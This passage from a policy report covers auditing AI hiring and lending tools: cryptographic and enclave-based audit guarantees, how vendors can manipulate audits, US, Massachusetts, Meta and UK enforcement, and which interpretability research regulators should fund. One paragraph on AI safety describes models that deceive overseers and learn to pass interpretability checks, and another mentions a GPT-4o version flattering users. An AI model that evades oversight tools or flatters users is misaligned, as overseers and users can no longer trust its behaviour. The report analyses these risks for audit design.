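This defense is weaker when the task is harder. In the hiring example, suppose experts have rated all 400 test résumés, and an unmanipulated tool typically disagrees with them on 60. If the auditor flags tools with more than 80 disagreements, the vendor's eight false answers will go unnoticed. If unmanipulated tools disagreed with the experts on only four résumés and the limit were eight, the same false answers could easily push the tool over the limit. Experts often disagree about who is a good candidate, so the defense will probably be weak for hiring.

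*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method that tolerates some false answers. Its guarantee requires the chance of falsification to stay below one half, even for the answers that matter most. A vendor that always falsified a few decisive answers would violate that condition.

### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

Cryptography can tie a test result to one model without revealing the model. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model that prevents the company from swapping it later. It then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the test result, which reveals nothing else about the model. After the audit, the company can attach a similar proof to each decision to show that the same model made it.

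FairProof is a system for proving that a model treats similar individuals alike. *Certified but Private* (2026) notes that the time needed for a proof grows exponentially with the number of neurons. FairProof is therefore impractical for large models. Other systems prove fairness from group totals, which gives weaker guarantees.

A valid proof of a model's accuracy can also mislead if the company saw the test data before committing to the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a company can forge training data so that an ordinary training run produces a model that passes the test and fails elsewhere. One such model was certified as over 99% accurate but scored below 30% on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published certification schemes reviewed in the paper were at least partly vulnerable. The paper proposes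 that the company commit to a model first, which is then tested on fresh, independent data.

Auditors can be dishonest too. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company that manipulates an audit through one of the several auditors conducting it. A proof can show that an auditor calculated correctly, but not that the numbers came from the model's real answers. The paper proposes checking each auditor's new reports against their past ones.

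Secure hardware is more practical for larger models. The model and the test run inside a secure enclave, which even the computer's operator can't read or alter. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the processor signs a report containing a fingerprint of the code and settings. The report also includes a fresh challenge from the person checking it, so the operator can't reuse an old report.

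*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that links a model's test results to its later answers. The prototype ran a compressed version of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a hardware enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens this way cost $5.80 and was about 110 times slower than running the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor, which cost $0.12. The researchers expect secure graphics processors to reduce the extra cost to about five times the ordinary price. Everyone still has to trust the hardware maker, and attackers have found weaknesses in such systems before.

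Neither technology can show that the test covered the right people, that the employer handed over every record, or that five points was a lawful tolerance. For the hiring tool, the fingerprint would also have to cover the vendor's instructions to the language model. Otherwise the vendor could keep the certified model and instruct it to deduct points for career gaps. The AI developer holds the model's weights, so it would have to supply the part of the fingerprint that covers them.

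### Comparing practical defenses

Most regulators will have to rely on simpler measures for now.

| Defense | What it can expose or prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests through the public page | A special model for auditors, or answers tuned to known cases | The auditor may see only rejections and invitations |
| Production logs | A difference between the version tested and the version that scored real applicants | The company keeps the logs and could alter them |
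| No logging of the inspector's activity | Tuning the system to the inspector's questions | The inspector must verify that logging is off, and a model may still recognize a test |
| Whistleblowers | A second model, discarded test results, or orders to deceive | Nobody can schedule them, and their claims still need checking |
| Penalties for deception | Cheating by companies that expect to be caught | High fines can make concealment more attractive |

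Unannounced tests are the closest equivalent to the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and they need little cooperation from the vendor. Production logs cover far more applicants. The auditor can check them against the employer's records and rerun a random sample on the recorded version of the tool. The European Commission can already order providers of general-purpose models to disable logging during an evaluation.

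Whistleblowers can supply evidence that tests usually can't, such as proof that a company deliberately built a second model or tried hundreds before choosing one. They can also tell an auditor which version to demand and which inputs to try.

*Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) reviews economic research which found that larger penalties increase the incentive to avoid detection. Suppose discrimination carries a €10 million fine, a company has a 20% chance of being audited, and an audit has a 50% chance of finding the violation. The expected fine is €1 million. If concealment lowers the audit's chance of finding the violation to 10%, the expected fine falls to €200,000, so concealment saves the company €800,000 on average. Doubling the fine would double that saving to €1.6 million.

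A separate penalty for deceiving the auditor can offset this, if the regulator has a realistic chance of proving the deception. Earlier research in the same review suggests that more frequent inspections encourage concealment, while more thorough ones encourage openness. In Lambin and Raizonville's own model, a company may also deliberately keep its algorithm hard to understand if a clearer one would make violations easier to find. These results are theoretical, but they favor spending a limited budget on fewer, deeper audits with unpredictable timing.

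## Turning findings into enforcement and follow-up

Suppose an audit that nobody manipulated finds that 25% of men and 18% of women reach the hiring tool's threshold, and that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The regulator still can't fine anyone until it has connected the gap to a breach of the law and the employer and the vendor have had their right to respond.

### From a gap to a violation

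US employment law sets out the steps unusually clearly. Under Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991, a disparate-impact case has three stages:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. This is another model or rule that serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap.

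Comparing who scores 70 or more, instead of who gets hired, helps to establish causation because it isolates the tool's part in the process. It may still be impossible to tell whether the vendor's instructions or the language model produced the gap. Title VII lets the court treat the whole decision process as one practice if the claimant can show that its elements can't be separated for analysis, so a claimant doesn't always need an explanation of the model's internals.

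In most US civil cases, the party with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not. Statistical significance measures how rarely chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. A z of 2.6 therefore doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that the employer broke the law, and the employer may be able to justify even a gap that isn't due to chance.

High accuracy is not automatically a justification, because the tool may be predicting past recruiters' choices instead of job performance.

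Before reaching a conclusion, the regulator should send the firm the data, calculations and failed test cases. The auditor should hold back a second set of test cases for the retest. The firm may be able to show that the auditor tested an old version or counted some applications twice. EU law likewise gives providers of general-purpose models procedural rights during an evaluation, such as the right to object to an appointed expert.

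### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Both dishonest companies and regulators can make use of the fact that many different models are about equally accurate. If an equally accurate model has a smaller gap between groups, the employer can't argue that accuracy requires the larger gap.

A search has five steps:

1. Write down the business need, how to measure it, and how much loss of accuracy would matter.
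2. Train many models. The developer can remove or replace inputs, give some training examples more weight, or change the random starting point.
3. Measure each model's accuracy and impact ratios on data that played no part in training.
4. Discard the models that don't meet the business need, and pick the one with the smallest gap from the rest.
5. Confirm the result on new applicants, and check that the gap hasn't grown for another group.

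Software can automate the second step by training each model to minimize

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where a larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap. The hiring tool's vendor can't easily retrain a language model that it rents, but it can try other instructions, scoring criteria or language models.

Suppose the vendor compares two versions of the tool on 600 men and 400 women. Experts have judged 150 of the men and 100 of the women to be qualified.

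| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 150 (25.0%) | 142 (23.7%) |
| Women selected | 72 (18.0%) | 80 (20.0%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Selected applicants who are qualified | 136 of 222 | 136 of 222 |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 114 of 250 | 114 of 250 |
| Correct decisions | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

Version B sends recruiters the same number of applications, and just as many of those applicants are qualified. The employer would struggle to explain why it needs version A.

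The comparison is less certain than it looks in the table. With 1,000 test cases, each accuracy figure has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the vendor tried 200 versions and kept the one with the best ratio, part of that version's result is probably luck, which is why the last step requires new applicants. The vendor also can't close the gap by setting a lower threshold for women, because Title VII forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by sex.

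### What examiners found at US lenders

The CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, ran such searches itself. Its *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of credit card lenders whose underwriting and pricing had disproportionately negative outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. Examiners used open-source software to build alternatives to the lenders' scoring models, keeping the same credit strategy and type of machine-learning algorithm. For most of the models reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully with comparable predictive performance.

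The examiners told the lenders to search for alternatives themselves. When a model produced a disparity, the lender had to document the specific business need the model served, set a benchmark for that need, and record why it chose one model over another.

Some models at auto lenders used more than a thousand inputs. The lenders kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much or looking for a substitute with a smaller effect on protected groups. They also hadn't checked that their method for choosing the reasons in refusal notices gave accurate reasons.

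These findings are good evidence that a regulator can carry out a search with ordinary tools and access to the lender's models. They are weaker evidence of how much a search can achieve, because the CFPB did not name the lenders or publish the size of the gaps before or after.

### What remains of US disparate-impact law

The legal basis for those instructions has since weakened. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) that Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. A year later, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which had included it since 1977. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau adopted the change as proposed,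 although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it.

Since 21 July 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as not covering disparate impact. Intentional discrimination in lending remains illegal, and lenders must still give accurate reasons for refusals. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

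Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII itself, and neither a president nor an agency can repeal a statute. A federal agency may decline to bring such a case, but a rejected applicant can still sue. In housing, the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims.

States can also enforce their own laws. Leung (2026), writing for a company that sells compliance templates, lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that still recognize disparate impact in lending. A national lender therefore has reason to test its models.

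### Massachusetts and the lender Earnest

On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student loan company Earnest. Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Paul Hastings, presented the settlement in *Disparate Impact Lives* as a sign that states would keep pursuing such cases.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document, sets out the allegations against Earnest. Until September 2017, the company's model for refinancing student loans scored applicants partly on the average default rate at the college they had attended, and Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points as a result. Until June 2023, the company automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card. Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and designed a later model to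 replicate decisions from the earlier process.

Employees chose the reasons for refusal notices from a drop-down menu that left out some of the factors in the model, such as the college's default rate. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. When Earnest automated the reasons, the software sometimes produced none, and an employee had to work out the reason without being able to see how the model had reached its decision. An auditor could have found the gaps in the menu by comparing it with the list of model inputs.

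Earnest denied breaking the law, so the settlement doesn't establish that it did. The company agreed to:

- stop using colleges' default rates and rankings;
- test its underwriting models every year, and also after events such as a model update;
- keep an inventory of each model's training data, parameters, dates of use and test results;
- use interpretable models, and be able to validate every reason in every refusal notice;
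- report to the attorney general, and supply raw data on request.

Earnest reviews its own compliance and does not have to hire an outside reviewer. It has up to 180 days for the review, 90 more to correct any problems and 60 more to report, so the first report could arrive 11 months after the settlement took effect. Annual reports follow for three years. If the attorney general believes Earnest is breaking the terms, the company gets ten days to respond before the state goes to court.

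The settlement sets no limit on the gap between groups. A ban on two inputs is easy to check, but other inputs may act as proxies for race, which makes the annual tests important. The attorney general had alleged violations of the federal credit act and the state's consumer protection law. The CFPB's new rule makes the federal act harder to rely on, so similar cases will probably depend more on state law.

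### Meta's housing advertisements

The US government's settlement with Meta set numerical limits. In June 2022, the Justice Department alleged that Facebook's algorithms used traits such as race and sex to decide who saw housing advertisements, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. A federal court in New York approved the settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act. It also gave up a tool that showed advertisements to people resembling an advertiser's existing audience.

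The more demanding obligation was to build a new delivery system, the Variance Reduction System. It compares the people who have seen an advertisement with the audience the advertiser chose, then adjusts delivery to make the two more alike. The "variance" is the share of views that would have to move from one demographic group to another for the two audiences to match. If women are 50% of the chosen audience and 62% of the people who see the advertisement, the variance is 12%.

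Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep the variance for sex at 10% or less in 91.7% of the covered housing advertisements. For estimated race or ethnicity, the target was 81.0%.

The consulting firm Guidehouse reviewed Meta's compliance. Meta proposed the firm and the Justice Department consented. Meta had to give Guidehouse the information it needed, and the court could settle disputes over access. Guidehouse had issued five reports by the end of 2024. It verified that Meta had met the targets for the first period, January to April 2023, and for January to April 2024.

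These reports do not establish that Meta's housing advertisements have stopped discriminating. In one period, Guidehouse calculated that 81.3% of one class of advertisements were within the 10% limit for estimated race, exactly matching Meta's figure. But Guidehouse used data supplied by Meta, and supplemented them with synthetic data because it had no disaggregated records. A reviewer in that position can catch arithmetical errors but is less likely to notice missing or altered records. The 10% limit also sets no maximum variance for the remaining advertisements, and errors in estimating race could hide part of a gap.

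Even so, the settlement is a useful model for regulators. It defined a measure, set targets, had an outsider check whether Meta met them and left a court to resolve disputes. Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta no longer has a court-ordered duty to meet the targets. A regulator that wants lasting change should decide before oversight ends who will test the system afterwards.

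### Effective challenge inside banks

A regulator can't retest every model, so it also depends on reviewers within firms. SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011, was the main US guidance for banks on model risk for 15 years. Its central idea was "effective challenge", in which objective, informed people critically examine a model and can get it changed.

Under SR 11-7, effective challenge of a model depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. At the hiring tool's vendor, a reviewer whose bonus depended on the launch date would have the wrong incentives. A skilled and independent reviewer would still achieve little if managers could ignore the findings.

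The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other federal bank regulators, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and still calls for effective independent challenge, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

But the guidance has little force. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators, as stating that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes. It covers a conventional credit-scoring model but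 probably not a tool that has a language model write an assessment of each borrower. Effective challenge remains a good standard for judging a firm's internal audit, but US bank examiners now have less power to insist on it.

### Continuing supervision in Britain

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has chosen to supervise AI under its existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervisory work and contact with firms.

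The examples introduce no new requirements, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). They cover testing results across customer groups, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruptions. The FCA holds firms responsible for AI services they buy, so a bank using a tool like the one in the hiring example couldn't simply blame the vendor. In a summary published as LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples.

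The FCA also helps firms as they put systems into use, through its AI Live Testing program, which it runs with Advai, a company that specializes in testing AI. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. In April 2026, a second group of eight, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing uses such as credit score insights and payments by AI agents, according to the FCA (2026). An evaluation is due in early 2027.

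This kind of supervision can catch problems that appear only after a launch or an update, which a single audit would miss. But the participants applied to join, and firms with something to hide are unlikely to apply. Officials who have helped a firm design its tests may also find it harder to criticize the results later. The program should therefore supplement unannounced inspections of other firms. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, has said that firms' reports of major incidents should include significant AI failures and near misses, which would help the regulator decide which firms to inspect.

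### A template for the audit report

An audit report should let a court understand the finding and let another auditor repeat the work. The template below uses the hiring example.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Women and men who applied for this job from January to June 2026 reached a score of 70 at the same rate. |
| Access | The employer's records of all 1,000 applications and the vendor's logs. No access to the model's internals. |
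| Method | Comparison of selection rates by self-reported sex, after checking the records against an independent count of applications. |
| Result | 150 of 600 men and 72 of 400 women reached 70, an impact ratio of 0.72. The evidence contradicts the claim. |
| Uncertainty | The 95% interval for the ratio is 0.56 to 0.93, and z is 2.6. |
| Limits | The audit covered one job and one version of the tool. It did not examine race, age or disability, or whether the employer can justify the gap. |
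| Remedy | The vendor confirms version B's results on new applicants and then installs it. The employer has recruiters read the rejected applications. |
| Retest date | 1 June 2027, or within 30 days of any change to the model, instructions or threshold. |

The auditor should attach the firm's reply to the report and state who paid for the audit. If the firm disputes a figure, the report should include both calculations, so that a judge can see whether the auditor and the firm disagree about the data or about the law.

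The retest needs as much planning as the original audit. If only 100 people have applied since the change, even the original version would probably show no statistically significant gap. The auditor can get a clearer answer by running both versions on the same new applicants to see how many results the change altered and for whom. Someone at the regulator also has to be responsible for the retest, since New York City's weak enforcement of Local Law 144 left many violations for others to find.

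## Choosing research that regulators can use

Many weaknesses in audits come from gaps in research. For example, nobody can yet certify that a language model ignores an applicant's sex, and estimates of race from names are often wrong. A funder who wants to close such gaps has to choose among proposals from researchers who all promise to make AI more accountable.

Suppose the funder can afford only one project. One team wants to map how the hiring tool's language model represents career gaps. Another wants to compare men's and women's scores when the employer has no record of applicants' sex. The map may be better science, but the comparison would let a regulator open cases it can't open now.

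Few interpretability researchers plan their work around such decisions. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them not actionable enough. They add that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas, and seldom credit them with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates models.

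### Seven questions about a proposal

A funder can ask each team:

1. Which decision would the result change? A regulator might open an investigation, reject a firm's stated reasons or order a retest.
2. What claim would it support? It is much easier to show that a bias exists than that none does.
3. What access does it assume? A method that needs the weights is no use to an authority that can demand only documents and data.
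4. Does it work if the firm is uncooperative? The firm might withhold records or show the auditor a different model.
5. Does it beat simpler methods, including plain statistics and repeated queries?
6. How much skill and time does it take? A method that only its inventors can run won't help an office of 40 people.
7. Could it become a standard? Two competent auditors who follow the written procedure should get the same result.

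An explanation can be accurate and still not help a regulator make a decision. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, imagine a lender that can approve loans using a risky, conservative or imprecise rule. The regulator wants to prevent the lender from using the risky rule when the training data point to bad conditions. If the risky and conservative rules treat most applicants the same way as each other, a summary of overall behavior will put both rules in the same category, and the regulator won't know whether to act. A cruder summary that separated the risky rule from the other two would be enough. A research team should therefore find out where the firm's and regulator's interests diverge before designing an explanation.

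The cost of a method also depends on when the regulator uses it. In the same example, Gillis and colleagues calculate that the regulator's expected payoff is at most 2 if it never examines how the lender used its training data. Inspecting every model before release, at a cost of c, gives a payoff of 2.75 − c. The regulator could instead inspect only when a risky rule has coincided with bad economic conditions, which happens a quarter of the time. If the threat of inspection is enough to deter the lender, the payoff is 2.75 − c/4.

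With c = 1, inspecting every model gives 1.75, which is worse than never inspecting. Inspecting only after trouble gives 2.5. An expensive method can therefore be worth developing if the regulator needs it only occasionally. But the regulator must be able to examine the model and data as they were before the trouble, so research on preserving old versions may be a good complement.

Many proposals are weakest on comparison with simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives a practical case, though he works on interpretability and wants the field to succeed. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its behavior, traced the causes through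 informal analysis, and corrected the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find the responsible weights or activations.

To check whether a method is ready to become a standard, a funder can have several laboratories apply it to the same hiring tool with a planted bias. If their results disagree, the method needs more work before a standards body adopts it.

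### Concreteness and validation

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if its findings about a model guide decisions toward some goal outside interpretability. They judge this on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action someone should take, and validation is how well they have shown that it works.

A paper on the hiring tool that ended with "our findings could inform work on fairness" would score low on both concreteness and validation. A paper that specified exactly which activations the vendor should edit, but never tested the edit, would be concrete but not validated. Karvonen and Marks's study scores well on both because it specified an edit and measured how much that edit narrowed the gap in interview rates.

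Orgad and colleagues set further conditions for policy research. A method should make new forms of oversight feasible, cost less than blunt measures such as pausing a system's release, and make sense to non-experts. The tests are sensible, but the paper doesn't set a threshold for any of them. It is a position paper, and nobody has yet shown that funders who apply its criteria pick better projects.

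Orgad and colleagues also concede that a central task for regulation, verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, is "largely unsolved, even for public or open-weight models".

Testing can't solve this problem either, because there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that GPT-2, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, could receive about 10⁹⁴ different texts of just 20 tokens, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. The number of possible résumés is far larger still, since a résumé is usually hundreds of tokens long.

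Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network can't respond in a certain way to any input in a given range, so inputs don't have to be tested one at a time. Researchers have applied it to networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, but many of the methods are too complex to use on today's leading models. It would also require a mathematical definition of the forbidden behavior, which is hard to write for a behavior like "penalizes women".

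A funder should be skeptical of any team that promises to certify a language model as free of hidden bias. A more credible team would plant biases of different kinds and strengths in test models, then report how many its method missed. Reuel and colleagues suggest such experiments for checking evaluations in general, but warn that they may not work for properties that appear only in the most capable models.

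### Other ways to set priorities

Reuel and colleagues wrote their catalog of open problems for researchers and funders. They sort the problems by task, such as assessment, access or verification, and by target, which can be data, computing hardware, models, or systems in use. The catalog includes about 100 example questions and is a good way to find neglected problems, but they aren't ranked. Reuel and colleagues don't take a position on which proposals are desirable or claim that all the problems can be solved.

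One of their questions, how to verify that the version in use is the one the auditor tested, deserves high priority for audits. A question about detecting AI-generated images may matter a great deal to society, but answering it may not help an employment regulator.

Reuel and colleagues also warn against relying on technical fixes for social problems. Research funding would not have repaired New York City's line for complaints about hiring tools.

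A different approach starts from requirements that public buyers already use. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* examines two procurement checklists, one from the Canadian government and one from the World Economic Forum. For each requirement, it distinguishes between what experts can check now, what needs new technical work, and what needs other disciplines. The underlying argument is that a requirement gives little protection if nobody can check whether it has been met.

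Once someone has chosen a measure to monitor, such as the gap in selection rates, tracking it and flagging unusual values is fairly easy. Tracking dozens of measures produces many false alarms, which technical research could help reduce. Deciding which measures matter to applicants requires people who know employment law and the workplace.

The same exercise can show that an explanation is the wrong thing to fund. If an AI system diagnoses COVID from someone's voice and the person thinks the result is wrong, an ordinary COVID test would be more useful than an account of which sounds influenced the system. Likewise, a job applicant rejected by an AI system might prefer to have a recruiter read the application.

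The checklist approach ties research to an existing demand, which is its main advantage over a general catalog. But *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* assumes that enough qualified people are available to do the checking. Most regulators don't have enough of them, so a funder's criteria should also include the skills and time that checking requires.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* focuses more on national security and technological leadership. It urges the US government to make interpretability a strategic research priority and to set up research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organizations. Under these agreements, adversarial testing would identify weaknesses for interpretability researchers to work on. The memo also recommends that federal agencies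 prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses.

That preference would require ranking systems by interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that this is currently difficult and that standard metrics may be premature. Until such metrics exist, vendors could earn the preference with attractive diagrams of a model's internals. A city buying a hiring tool would do better to reward something it can measure, such as how often the tool's stated reasons prove correct when an auditor changes the facts in a résumé.

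Some AI safety researchers set much stricter criteria because they worry about models that deliberately deceive their overseers. They ask how much of the model a tool covers, how wide a range of properties it can detect, and whether it still works when the model has learned to evade it. A regulator investigating career gaps doesn't need a tool that covers the whole model. But because of the risk of evasion, every auditor should ask whether the developer used the same tool during training. If so, training may have taught the model to pass the tool's checks without removing the problem, and a clean result is weaker evidence.

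### Five agendas compared

The ratings below are judgments about what each line of research could give a regulator by the end of 2029. They draw on published experiments but were not calculated with a formula, and a funder with a different purpose could reasonably disagree with them.

| Research agenda | Changes a decision | Supports a clear claim | Needs little access | Withstands an uncooperative firm | Beats simpler methods | Cheap to use | Could become a standard |
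|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome tests without group data | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
| Manipulation-proof audits | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Faithful explanations | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Tools for finding hidden behaviors | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Full reverse-engineering of models | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |

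Outcome tests without group data rank highest because regulators already know how to use the results. They can compare selection rates, but often the only information they lack is the applicants' sex or ethnic origin. The Dutch investigation of student grants showed that a national statistics office can supply this information without revealing anyone's origin to the agency under investigation.

The remaining technical work is modest. Researchers could reduce the errors in inferred race, protect people in small groups, and let two organizations match records without showing them to each other. They could borrow from OpenSAFELY, a platform that lets researchers analyze patients' health records without seeing the raw data, which Reuel and colleagues mention. The ratings for access and uncooperative firms are no higher than "fair" because the law has to permit the match and the firm has to hand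 over complete records.

Regulators need manipulation-proof audits because testing the wrong model doesn't help them. Secure hardware can tie a test result to one version of a model, but Reuel and colleagues note that developers may change their models more often than auditors can examine them. The hiring tool's certificate would become invalid whenever the vendor changed the model or its instructions. The most useful projects would make secure hardware cheaper to use or establish which changes are too small to require a new audit. Until then, regulators can guard against manipulation more cheaply with unannounced tests.

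Legal demand is strongest for research on faithful explanations, because of US credit rules and the EU's right to an explanation. But an auditor can often disprove a stated reason by changing one fact and rerunning the model, so any new method of ranking inputs has to improve on that test. O'Shaughnessy concludes that explanation techniques are often too complex and uncertain for policy use, which is another reason against funding more of them.

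Researchers could choose better projects within this agenda, such as developing realistic ways to change one fact in a résumé without altering others, or testing which baseline gives credit applicants the most useful reasons. They should include studies with real applicants, because research cited by Orgad and colleagues suggests that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance on a task.

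Tools for finding hidden behaviors mostly produce leads. In AuditBench, the best tools needed no access to the model's internals, and the white-box tools, which do need it, often added nothing to ordinary conversation with the model. Researchers should next test both kinds on behaviors that nobody planted and publish how often they raise false alarms. This work is more useful to the AI Office than to an equality regulator, because the AI Office must look for dangers that haven't yet harmed anyone.

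Full reverse-engineering aims to "completely specify a neural network's computation", as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) puts it, perhaps as explicitly as a programmer's outline of the code. Its ratings are low because it may not be ready by the deadline. The Federation of American Scientists cites an AI industry estimate that reliable understanding of models' internals could take five to ten years.

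Reverse-engineering also has the largest possible reward of the five agendas, because a complete and correct account of a model could show that a dangerous mechanism is absent, which none of the others can do in general. Reverse-engineering is a reasonable bet for a national science agency with a long horizon, but a poor one for a regulator that needs evidence for next year's cases.

### Objections to choosing by usefulness

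Choosing projects by their usefulness could exclude valuable work that has no practical purpose yet. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, urges researchers to pursue fundamental questions, such as what it means to think, even if the answers have no practical use. Bau's example is Galileo, who in 1609 showed Venice's senators that they could see distant ships through his telescopes. The senators valued the military use and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest to see, and found the moons of Jupiter.

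The story illustrates that nobody can predict everything a new instrument will reveal. But Galileo was not looking around idly, as a reader pointed out to Bau, who agreed and added that Copernicus's theory had shaped Galileo's curiosity. The story also leaves out the curious people who found nothing, so a funder can't use it to decide how much to spend on curiosity. It does suggest that practical and exploratory work can help each other, since Galileo relied on glass from the spectacle industry.

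Interpretability researchers disagree about how to strike this balance. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, to which Bau was responding, recommends choosing a meaningful goal and a "proxy task", a smaller test that shows whether the work is making progress. It supports exploratory projects if they eventually show results on such a task. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends pursuing full understanding, but calls for increasingly strict measures of success. But under a stricter measure, a better result can look no more impressive than an older one. Funders could help by paying for rigorous replications that journal and conference reviewers might find dull.

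Potts would rely on large amounts of adversarial testing for near-term decisions about risk and invest seriously in interpretability for the long term. This division seems the most sensible. Regulators can pay for methods they will soon need, and science agencies can fund curiosity-driven research without requiring it to help win a particular case.

Another objection is that law changes faster than research. A team that began work in 2022 on the CFPB's circular about complex credit models would have seen the bureau withdraw it in 2025. The EU's requirements for hiring tools won't apply until December 2027, and lawmakers could change them again.

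This is a good reason not to build a method around one regulator's form or threshold, but a weaker reason to avoid legal questions altogether, because some needs remain when the rules change. The duty to give accurate reasons for refusing credit outlasted the circular, and measuring gaps between groups is still useful to the US states that recognize disparate impact. A funder can ask each team which parts of its work would still be useful if the law it cites no longer applied.

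Understanding models better can also help developers build more powerful ones. Orgad and colleagues report that research on induction heads, components that help a language model learn from examples in its prompt, influenced the design of Mamba, a newer type of model. They consider such improvements a benefit of interpretability, but researchers who think AI is advancing too quickly see them as a drawback.

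The risk differs greatly between projects. A better estimate of applicants' ethnic origin won't make a language model more capable, whereas a detailed account of how models learn might. Funders should consider this risk especially for reverse-engineering, and could ask teams to say in advance which findings they would share only with auditors. However, other researchers couldn't then check those findings.

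### Requiring interpretability or only its disclosure

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes legally requiring companies to use interpretability because the field is too undeveloped for lawmakers to know what to ask for. Amodei preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which ones were acting more responsibly. Anthropic has a large interpretability program and would probably look good under such a rule, but the argument that the field is too undeveloped for a mandate doesn't depend on that.

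For some uses, the law already comes close to requiring interpretable models. Amodei notes that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage assessments where the law requires explainable decisions. Massachusetts went further in a settlement that requires Earnest to use interpretable models. This is feasible for credit data in rows and columns. For such data, *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* lists decision trees and several other kinds of model that people can understand directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for using such models instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards.

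A general mandate of that kind could still have significant drawbacks. In Blattner and colleagues' test on credit card accounts, complex models under a well-chosen condition predicted repayment better than simple models and produced a smaller gap between groups.

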